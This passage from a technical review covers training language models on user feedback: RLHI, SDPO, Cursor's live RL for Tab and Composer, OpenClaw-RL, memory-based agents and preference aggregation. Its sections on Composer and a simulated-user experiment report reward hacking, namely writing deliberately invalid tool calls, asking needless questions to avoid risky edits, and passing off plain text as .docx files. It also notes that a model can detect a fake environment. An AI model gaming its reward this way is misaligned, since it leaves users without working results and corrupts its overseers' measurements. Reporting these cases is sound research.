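Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran two controls. For one, they had the same answers rewritten from scratch, without the follow-up message. For the other, they used the same reward model without personas. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard benchmarks of how well models answer requests. In the user evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original and judged which one the user would prefer, based on a persona drawn from that user's history.

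| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | User evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 34.7 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites using follow-ups | 35.2 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Rewards without personas | 77.0 | 64.4 | 48.4 |
| Rewards with personas | 77.9 | 64.3 | 52.5 |

The AlpacaEval columns are length-controlled win rates, and every model in the user evaluation had a persona in its prompt. Very little of the headline 77.9% result comes from learning from users, since the reward model without personas already reached 77.0%. Follow-up messages added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, but they added 7.6 on the user evaluation, which is the study's best evidence that the content of the messages helps.

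Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. The judges didn't compare the RLHI models with the controls, so their votes don't show how much of this preference came from users' words and how much from more training.

User-guided rewrites improved the user evaluation by more than 20 points with quality filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. Variety among users also helped, as data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from 10. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained reward models on WildChat. Preference training beat ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

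A less visible weakness is that Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models. The users were reacting to ChatGPT's original answers, so a complaint about a missing example may now follow an answer that includes one.

Jin and colleagues also report that user-guided rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, a simulated user commented on 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems, taken from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. Each comment pointed to the first wrong step, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The result shows that a model can learn from being told where an error is. But the comments relied on careful expert marking, and someone who asks for help with a maths problem often can't find the faulty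 step. The experiment also had no from-scratch control.

### Scoring an old answer in hindsight

RLHI needs a new answer for each piece of feedback it learns from. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) to avoid this. SDPO relies on the fact that language models can often fix a mistake once someone has pointed it out.

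1. The policy answers the conversation so far, x, with a response y, and the user replies with a message o.
2. The same model receives x again, together with o and an instruction to use this future message as a guide.
3. The model writes nothing new. It computes how probable each token of y, meaning each word or piece of a word, would have been with o in view.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that look better in hindsight and lowers the probability of those that look worse.

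The change for token i is its advantage:

Aᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) )

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO as the answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Advantage |
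|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. The words "water is wet" get little penalty because they are a natural continuation after the comma, with or without the complaint. A single low score for the whole response would have made "YES" less likely too.

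The update is the policy gradient from RLHF with Aᵢ in place of r − b. On average, it has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence between the policy and its hindsight version at every token. The method counts as self-distillation because the model is its own teacher.

SDPO is also robust by design to irrelevant messages. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the response. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages.

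### Results on real conversations and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contained about 50,000 responses with a user follow-up. WildFeedback is a subset of WildChat that Shi and colleagues selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, rising from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on the hard maths and coding prompts of ArenaHard-v2. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Neither of the two Olmo 3 models gained as much as two points on any measure.

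When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but fell to 13.4 on the hard prompts. Selecting conversations with feedback therefore helped, although SDPO worked much better on unselected ones than one might expect.

The data was off-policy because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged responses, so training adjusted the probability of text that a Qwen model might never produce. Imitating those responses doesn't explain the gains, since ordinary fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Shuffling the follow-ups between conversations as a control would show more directly how much the users' messages contributed.

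Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether SDPO can adapt to one person by having Qwen3-8B simulate a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries and commented on each answer from Qwen3-4B. A judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the trained model quickly reversed what it had learned.

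*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three newer models and found average win rates of 84.5% to 89.0% over the untrained versions. Its users, too, were simulated and gave feedback after every response. Real users comment on style much less often. In the summary experiment, the same model with the same profile was both user and judge, so the policy only had to learn what that model classed as a casual summary.

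### The assumptions behind the hidden-reward argument

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect SDPO to the hidden reward that RLHF tries to estimate. They assume that a user chooses message o with probability proportional to p(o|x) × e^(r(x,y,o)), so people tend to send the messages that bring them the most reward. They also assume that the model treats the message as a Bayesian would treat evidence:

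π(y|x, o) ∝ π(y|x) × p(o|x, y)

The average advantage of a whole response is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where Z is a normalising term. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and offer the result as an interpretation.

The Bayesian assumption fits the YES-or-NO example badly. Suppose the model gives a one-word answer half the time and a full sentence half the time, and the user complains after 80% of the sentences and 1% of the one-word answers. A Bayesian who reads the complaint will be 99% sure that the answer was a sentence. This gives the sentence an advantage of +0.68, so training would reinforce it. In practice, SDPO discourages the sentence because it prompts the model to use the message as guidance for a better answer.

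The normalising term Z causes another difficulty because, unlike the extra term in DPO, it depends on the response and doesn't cancel. A higher advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward, so the case for SDPO has to rest on its experiments.

### When feedback made models worse

Liu and colleagues had already tested whether the content of complaints improves training, with mixed results. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, where people were mostly trying out chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback, giving it either the request alone or the request with the old answer and the user's follow-up. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per setting.

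| Model and data | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with follow-up | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Follow-ups helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for testing, but hurt in all four on WildBench, which consists of longer and more complex requests from real users. On WildBench, both Vicuna models ended up below the 26.0 that Vicuna scored before any training.

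Complaints didn't reliably identify a model's weak points either. On WildBench, training on answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well as training on answers to requests that had drawn complaints. A simpler method, which encourages responses that users praised and discourages those they criticised, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. For instance, if the developer asked for comments in the code, a model trained on that exchange might add comments for someone who asked only for code.

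### Do the newer methods answer this objection?

RLHI partly answers this. Jin and colleagues also compared rewrites with and without the follow-up, and found that it clearly helped on the user evaluation. They had added filters, personas and preference pairs, and the filters mattered most. On the two standard benchmarks, the follow-ups still added almost nothing. These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues more than they contradict them, because a follow-up can reveal what one person wants without helping much with someone else's clear request.

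SDPO improved most benchmark scores without any rewriting. But it lowered scores on hard prompts in two cases, one with a small model and the other with unselected conversations, and neither SDPO nor RLHI has results on WildBench. The newer methods have reduced the problem, but there is no evidence yet that they solve it where it was worst.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply more directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, where they argue that the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in code. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback on the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On 1,000 cases of real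 feedback, the rates with and without it were 89% and 70% for Gemini, and 53% and 26% for Qwen.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two answers without seeing the feedback. For the Gemini 3 Flash answers, it chose the fixed one in just 54.6% of the planted-error cases and 34% of the real ones. Models had trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves, and style influenced their choices too much.

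The finding is also a problem for RLHI, which discards a rewrite if a reward model rates it below the original. This filter may discard some of the corrections that only the user could have suggested.

The reply doesn't fully establish that feedback works as training data, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but didn't train a model. Their check also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. And a judge that overlooks corrections doesn't easily explain the drop from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, because the test requests there were new and had no complaint to address.

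Another source of noise in their data is feedback that reflects one person's preferences. An automatic check found that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is valid only for that person. Training one shared model on all such messages would make individual tastes the default for everyone.

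### Praise and complaints that mislead

Some feedback is misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for answering a harmful request. Complaints can also mislead when a model rightly refuses such a request.

Peng and colleagues measured how much damage such complaints can do. They trained a reward model directly on reactions in WildChat, sorted into four levels from rejection to explicit satisfaction. The model estimates the chances that a reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and the reward is 1 plus their sum. For example, chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. On a test in which style is a poor guide to correctness, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best conventional reward model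 in the comparison.

Peng and colleagues corrected the labels of 572 training examples (about 0.3% of the 186,000) in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. A 4-billion-parameter version recognised that a refusal was the better answer in 90.4% of the relevant test cases with these corrections, but in only 28.5% without them.

Mistaking politeness for approval can be just as harmful. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small models online shopping tasks and trained them each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from a simulated user's reaction. On the first night of three of the five runs, that judge mistook one to three polite farewells, such as "thanks for trying", for approval. The models in those runs almost stopped buying anything and never recovered. A later judge, which first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict,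 classified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%.

Interpreting users' replies more accurately can't reveal whether a task succeeded if the users don't know themselves. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had actually changed their booking or order. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The same problem arises when a developer writes "great, thanks" before running the code.

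## Updating a deployed system from live use

A developer may thank the model before running its code, but a company that also makes the code editor can check an hour later whether the code is still there. The company can then use that evidence to update the model the developer is using. The WildChat methods instead learned from old conversations with a different model.

Updating a deployed system in this way is a loop with six steps:

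1. Serve the current model to users.
2. Record what users do with its output.
3. Convert their behaviour into rewards.
4. Train the model on those rewards.
5. Test the new version for anything that got worse.
6. Release it and start again.

The loop has to be fast to keep the data on-policy, because each update makes earlier reactions out of date. Engineers can partly correct for this by weighting each old output by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that production systems log each action's probability for this purpose. If an update raises a suggestion's probability from 20% to 30%, the weight is 1.5. If the probability rises from 1% to 50%, the weight is 50, so a single careless keystroke counts fifty times. Frequent releases keep the weights close to 1.

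### When Cursor Tab should make a suggestion

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of such a loop. Its Tab model predicts the developer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Developers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Because wrong suggestions distract developers and some edits can't be predicted, the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

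One solution is a second model that filters out weak suggestions. GitHub Copilot had such a filter in 2022, which calculated a score from 11 features and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, instead trained the Tab model itself, using a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

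0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth +0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. Showing nothing is worth 0, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would raise this threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps elsewhere in the code.

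Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so developers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell by about 30%.

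Cursor chooses the threshold, though, and in this simple version it is the same for everyone. A developer who is currently wary of the suggestions might want fewer of them than one who trusts them. Developers also accept suggestions before they have tested the code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and updates all the model's weights. The new version must pass tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, before release. Even with on-policy data the rewards are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch.

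Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward. Users may send fewer dissatisfied messages because they are happier or because they have given up. The persistence of edits is stronger evidence, since developers have had time to read and run the code, but an edit with an unnoticed bug also persists.

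### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that the surrounding software carries out. Cursor's engineers originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

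Training favoured broken calls even though it never rewarded them. This is probably because genuine attempts at hard tasks kept failing and losing probability, and some of that probability moved to broken calls, which were discarded and so never penalised. Discarding data can therefore change what a model learns even when the data looks useless.

In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, so asking a question let it avoid the lower reward that a bad edit could bring. Its editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring. The engineers then changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though the post doesn't explain how.

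The Tab reward helps explain what went wrong. A withheld suggestion earns 0, which makes sense for autocomplete because the developer hadn't asked for anything. If an agent's question also earns 0, asking is better than any edit with a negative expected reward, no matter how many questions the developer has already answered. The agent's reward therefore overvalued clarifying questions, which standard preference training tends to undervalue.

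### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any stage from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with because real users need working code and are less forgiving than a simulation, where cheating simply earns a higher score. Each hack in live use therefore serves as a bug report.

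This argument holds only if users' displeasure reaches the reward or the engineers, and in both of Cursor's examples the reward did not capture it. Developers who received a broken tool call or a pointless question were presumably annoyed, yet training continued to reinforce the behaviour. The pointless questions came to light through a separate measure, the editing rate. A team that trains in simulation can also monitor separate measures.

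Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found a reward hack in an experiment that used only simulated users. Their agent learned to save plain text under a .docx file name, and a simulated user still gave it partial credit for the content. Without a check on file formats, the training reward collapsed after step 40. Once invalid files received a reward of zero, the training reward rose steadily.

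A stronger advantage of live training is realism. Simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer, and even a simulated computer may be unconvincing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake. A model that behaves differently in simulation could pass every simulated test and still fail with users.

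Users offer much less protection against hacks that they like or can't see, such as flattery or a hidden bug. Cursor still relies heavily on simulation, and it credits the improvements in the later *Composer 2.5* partly to more complex training environments.

### OpenClaw-RL: scores and hints from the next message

Cursor's posts leave out the full reward functions. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in much more detail. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's own device.

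Separate servers answer requests, judge earlier answers and train the model at the same time, so users never wait for training. The judge can also be a larger, slower model than the one users talk to. The training server sends new weights to the serving one only at set points. A session label on each request keeps different users' conversations apart. The system trains only on the agent's main responses, not on background work such as organising memory.

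The user's next message can provide two signals about the previous answer. The evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1, which the judge decides by a majority of several votes. The directive signal is a short hint about what to change, which the judge writes only if the message contains a meaningful correction. For example, "You should have checked the file first" produces both a score and a hint, while "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score.

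Training on hints is a form of self-distillation, like SDPO, except that the model sees the judge's hint instead of the user's raw message. The loss for each token combines the two signals:

L = w₁ × L_score + w₂ × L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. L_score is a policy-gradient loss that applies one score to the whole response. L_hint pulls each token towards the probabilities the model gives once it has seen the hint. Every judged answer has a score, but scores contain much less information than hints, which are less common.

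A vague or mistaken hint can pull the model towards text it would almost never write, which makes training unstable. OpenClaw-RL therefore compares several candidate hints. At each position in the answer, it takes the model's four most probable tokens and counts how many remain in the top four when the model receives the hint. It uses the hint that keeps the most tokens on average. It also limits the change in any token's log-probability to between −1 and 1, so the gap of −3.22 for the comma in the YES-or-NO example would count as −1.

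With selected hints, a 32-billion-parameter model needed an average of 12.5 sessions to satisfy its users. It needed 16.1 with random hints, which was no better than the 15.8 it needed with scores alone. A possible drawback is that the rule favours hints that involve small changes, even when the user wants something very different.

### Ten sessions with simulated users

Wang and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments with a language model. It played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The opening message of a session never mentioned the preference. They counted a preference as learned once the agent's first response satisfied it in three sessions in a row. The main results, for a 4-billion-parameter model, include Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store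 memories without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The headline figure of 10.3 sessions comes from a single model that learned from all three users. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than storing memories. Sharing a model probably helped because each preference applied to a different kind of task, so none conflicted. Two students with opposite tastes in homework answers would be a harder test.

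The preferences were also simpler and easier to satisfy than real users' preferences usually are. For the teaching assistant, for example, a grading response was detailed enough if it had at least 100 tokens.

### Changing the weights or only the memory

An agent can improve without any change to its weights if it writes down what it learns and looks it up later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in July 2026 with Spark, a memory system made by their employer. Their agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times. It could always search about 700 policy documents, and an attempt counted as a success if the bank's database ended up in the right state.

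After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule for what to do in a given situation. In one condition it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, the success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when the agent learned of success or failure alone, and 17.0% when it also saw corrections. Corrections raised the rate for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

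Most of this improvement came from meeting the same requests again. On the first attempt, Mistral solved 6 requests without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. On the fourth attempt, it solved 23 with corrections. Requests late in the first attempt could draw on lessons from most of the others, but those lessons barely helped. Tablan and colleagues attribute this weak transfer to the benchmark, in which each request tends to depend on its own rule. They also point out that the simulated customer varied what it said, so the agent had to recognise a situation and couldn't just repeat an answer.

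Even with memory, the agent sometimes failed requests it had already solved. After solving a request, it succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time when it had learned from verdicts and 65% when it had learned from corrections. A rule general enough to be useful can also be misapplied to similar cases.

Stored rules have the clear advantage that another model can read them. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% with the rules Claude had written, well above its rate with its own rules. Claude also improved with Mistral's rules, from 24.8% to 31.4%. Changes to a model's weights are harder to transfer to a different model.

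In November 2026, Tan and colleagues compared memory and weight updates. Their agent worked through 1,800 AI research tasks or 2,000 office tasks, with one attempt and one piece of simulated feedback per task. They then tested it on 200 new tasks of the same kind. The deployed model was Gemma4-E4B, which is small enough for users to run themselves.

| Method | What it changes | Score on new research tasks | Score on new office tasks |
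|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | Written instructions | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | Stored successful cases | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Self-rewarded exploration | Weights | 41.2 | 46.8 |

REINFORCE++ learns only from the attempt that the user saw. Tan and colleagues propose self-rewarded exploration, which saves a copy of the files before each task. After the user gives feedback, a frozen copy of the original model turns it into a list of marking criteria. The agent then makes seven more attempts in isolated copies of the files. The frozen model marks these attempts, so the user has to evaluate only one result, and training favours the attempts with better marks.

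Weight updates were far ahead on research tasks, but on office tasks CASCADE did better than REINFORCE++ and was only 1.2 points behind self-rewarded exploration. User feedback accounts for only about 4 of the 20 points gained on research tasks, since the score still reached 37.4 when the frozen model wrote its marking criteria from the task description alone. This may help explain why the method coped well with bad feedback. In a shorter run with misleading comments on 80% of tasks, the score was 29.0, compared with 28.2 without any feedback.

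The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tablan and colleagues used strong models and repeated the same requests, conditions that favor memory. Tan and colleagues used new tasks and small models, which made poor use of written guidance. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B opened the available instructions less than 1% of the time, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 opened its instructions 80% of the time. Even when both models had the same instructions, GLM averaged 91.4 and Qwen 63.0 on the tasks that both completed.

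Memory seems the better choice for a strong model with recurring situations, and it leaves behind rules that people can read and correct. Weight updates are more attractive for a small model that has to learn general skills, but they take more compute. Self-rewarded exploration took 192.5 GPU-hours for the 1,800 research tasks, or about six minutes of GPU time per task. That is reasonable for a model shared by many users but a lot to repeat for a separate model for each user.

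### What other companies have disclosed

No other company appears to have published a comparable account of updating a language model's weights from users' reactions within hours. Replit, whose agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, has a nightly loop that changes prompts. In CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*, Replit's chief executive describes an internal agent that reads records of user sessions, looks for errors and signs of frustration, and proposes a new prompt for an A/B test. ZenML's *LLMOps database* explains that many Replit users don't write tests or read code, so the company can't count on them to notice faults. Replit also uses ViBench, a benchmark that checks whether the generated app works, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026).

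Warp, which makes a command-line tool for developers, updates its agent by editing files of written instructions. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes how a second agent compares the first agent's suggestions with people's responses and proposes a small edit to these files. The edit can go through ordinary code review before the first agent uses it. This gives people a direct way to understand and reject what the system has learned, which an update to billions of weights does not.

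### Forgetting and checks before release

New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model. Low-rank updates, which change the weights in only a few directions, move it less, and a KL penalty also limits the distance.

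Another remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old training material with the new. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model taught facts in several rounds retained 19.3% of its first task after five later updates, but 84.8% with rehearsal. Across 3,000 facts, however, recall with rehearsal was still only 31.0%, compared with 61.2% when the model trained on all of them at once.

Rehearsal can do harm when it replays outdated preferences. If the training mix keeps including data from when the developer was wary, the assistant will keep explaining code even though the developer no longer wants explanations. A benchmark for factual knowledge can't detect this problem because it counts any forgetting as a failure.

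Tan and colleagues used seven benchmarks, including tests of maths, science and coding, to check whether the models had lost general skills. The average score was 52.9 before deployment. After training with self-rewarded exploration, it was 55.2 for the research model and 52.9 for the office model. These scores suggest that the models kept their broad abilities, but the benchmarks don't measure whether a model has forgotten how a particular person likes to work.

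With frequent releases, small declines can also add up without being noticed. Suppose each new version is 0.2% worse than the last on some skill, too little for a test to detect. After 100 releases, or about three weeks at one release every five hours, the skill would have declined by 18%. A company can catch such drift by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

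Other industries use additional safeguards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions shadow tests, in which a new policy runs on live data without affecting anyone, and switchback experiments, in which a service alternates between policies to compare their effects. It also reports that companies usually confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of an existing system. At Meta, for instance, it only tunes the settings of an advertising bid controller. Much more can go wrong with Composer's loop, because it updates all the weights of a model that can edit files and run commands.

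Memory systems also need release checks, because a new stored rule can change an agent's behaviour just as new weights can. However, a rule is much easier to find and delete than a change in weights.

### When feedback arrives hours later

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours as agents take on longer background tasks. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result.

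Slow feedback conflicts with the need for on-policy data. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the developer's verdict applies to a version that has already been replaced. One verdict on hundreds of actions also doesn't show which of them mattered. A developer who rejects a day's work may be objecting to one bad decision in the first ten minutes.

OpenClaw-RL partly addresses this by scoring every step. The judge scores each action based on what happened next, such as an error message or a passed test, and training adds its average score to the reward for the final outcome. This raised the score on tasks that required calling tools from 0.19 to 0.25, and on tasks in a graphical interface from 0.31 to 0.33. These gains come from automatic environments in which the computer's response to each step is informative. Early steps are harder to judge when the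 only relevant evidence is whether the user likes the final result.

### Should a deployed system ever stop learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a system should keep learning after release if it can't reach the best possible policy and still receives a trustworthy reward. They identify four reasons why a frozen policy falls behind:

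- The system's own actions change its environment, as when an assistant's mistakes make a developer wary.
- Outside conditions change, for example when a software library gets a new version.
- The people responsible for the system change its goals.
- Situations arise that never came up in training.

The main examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft. In 2021 Lyft introduced a driver-passenger matching system that learns from live results, which increased the company's revenue by more than $30 million a year. Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments before the full release.

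Companies already retrain their models periodically, and Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of continual learning. They object that people decide when the updates happen, so an update may come too late. For bidirectional alignment, that human decision has some value because it lets people inspect a change before it reaches users. Warp's reviewed edits also let people do this, without waiting months for the next model.

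Another objection is that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also become unsafe as conditions change, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Their reply shows that both options carry risks, but not that continual learning is safer. Their argument also depends on a trustworthy reward, and they count suggestion acceptance rates as reliable feedback. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions suggest that it is hard to know in advance whether a reward is trustworthy.

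The results from Cursor Tab don't establish whether continued updates keep helping, because they compare a model trained on live feedback with an older model. They would look the same if Tab had learned everything useful in the first month and nothing afterwards. A direct test would freeze one version for a random group of developers, keep updating it for another group, and compare the two after several months.

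## Learning the preferences of individual users

Cursor's training loop updates one model for everyone. If one developer deletes every comment the assistant writes and another keeps asking for more, their feedback pushes the same weights in opposite directions, and faster updates don't resolve the conflict. Either training has to combine their preferences into one, or the assistant has to treat the two developers differently. Standard preference training combines them using a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

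### Pooled choices work like a vote

Suppose 60% of developers like bare code best and a full tutorial least, while the other 40% like the tutorial best and bare code least. Both groups put short comments second and vague comments third. The training data doesn't record who made each choice, so the reward model learns only how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Average chance of beating another answer |
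|---|---|---|---|
| Bare code | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| Short comments | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Vague comments | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Full tutorial | 4 | 1 | 40% |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by the last column. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for their place in each voter's ranking. Short comments therefore come first, although no developer likes them best. Bare code would beat any other answer 60% to 40% in a direct contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such an option as a known failure of the Borda count.

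The winner also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Without the vague comments, bare code scores 60%, short comments 50% and the tutorial 40%. Adding the vague comments makes short comments win, even though everybody ranks the vague comments below them. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In practice the pairs depend on what the policy writes, so the proof is only a rough guide to a deployed system.

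Short comments may be a sensible compromise, since bare code would give 40% of developers the answer they like least. But an assistant doesn't have to give every developer the same kind of answer.

Pooled choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose including this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. The average benefit is +1.2, yet 80% of choices go against including it. No algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because mild and strong preferences lead to the same choice. Giving extra weight to strong preferences is also risky, because it would favour whoever has the most extreme ones.

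Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer vague comments to short ones, the score for short comments would drop from 67% to 47%, and bare code would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answer explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of judgement separately. So the method can detect disagreement, but it can't identify which user wants which answer.

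### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each user's preferences as a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that the system infers.

1. An encoder reads several choices by one user and outputs a probability distribution q over possible values of z.
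2. The system draws a z from this distribution.
3. The reward model scores a response using both the response and z.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

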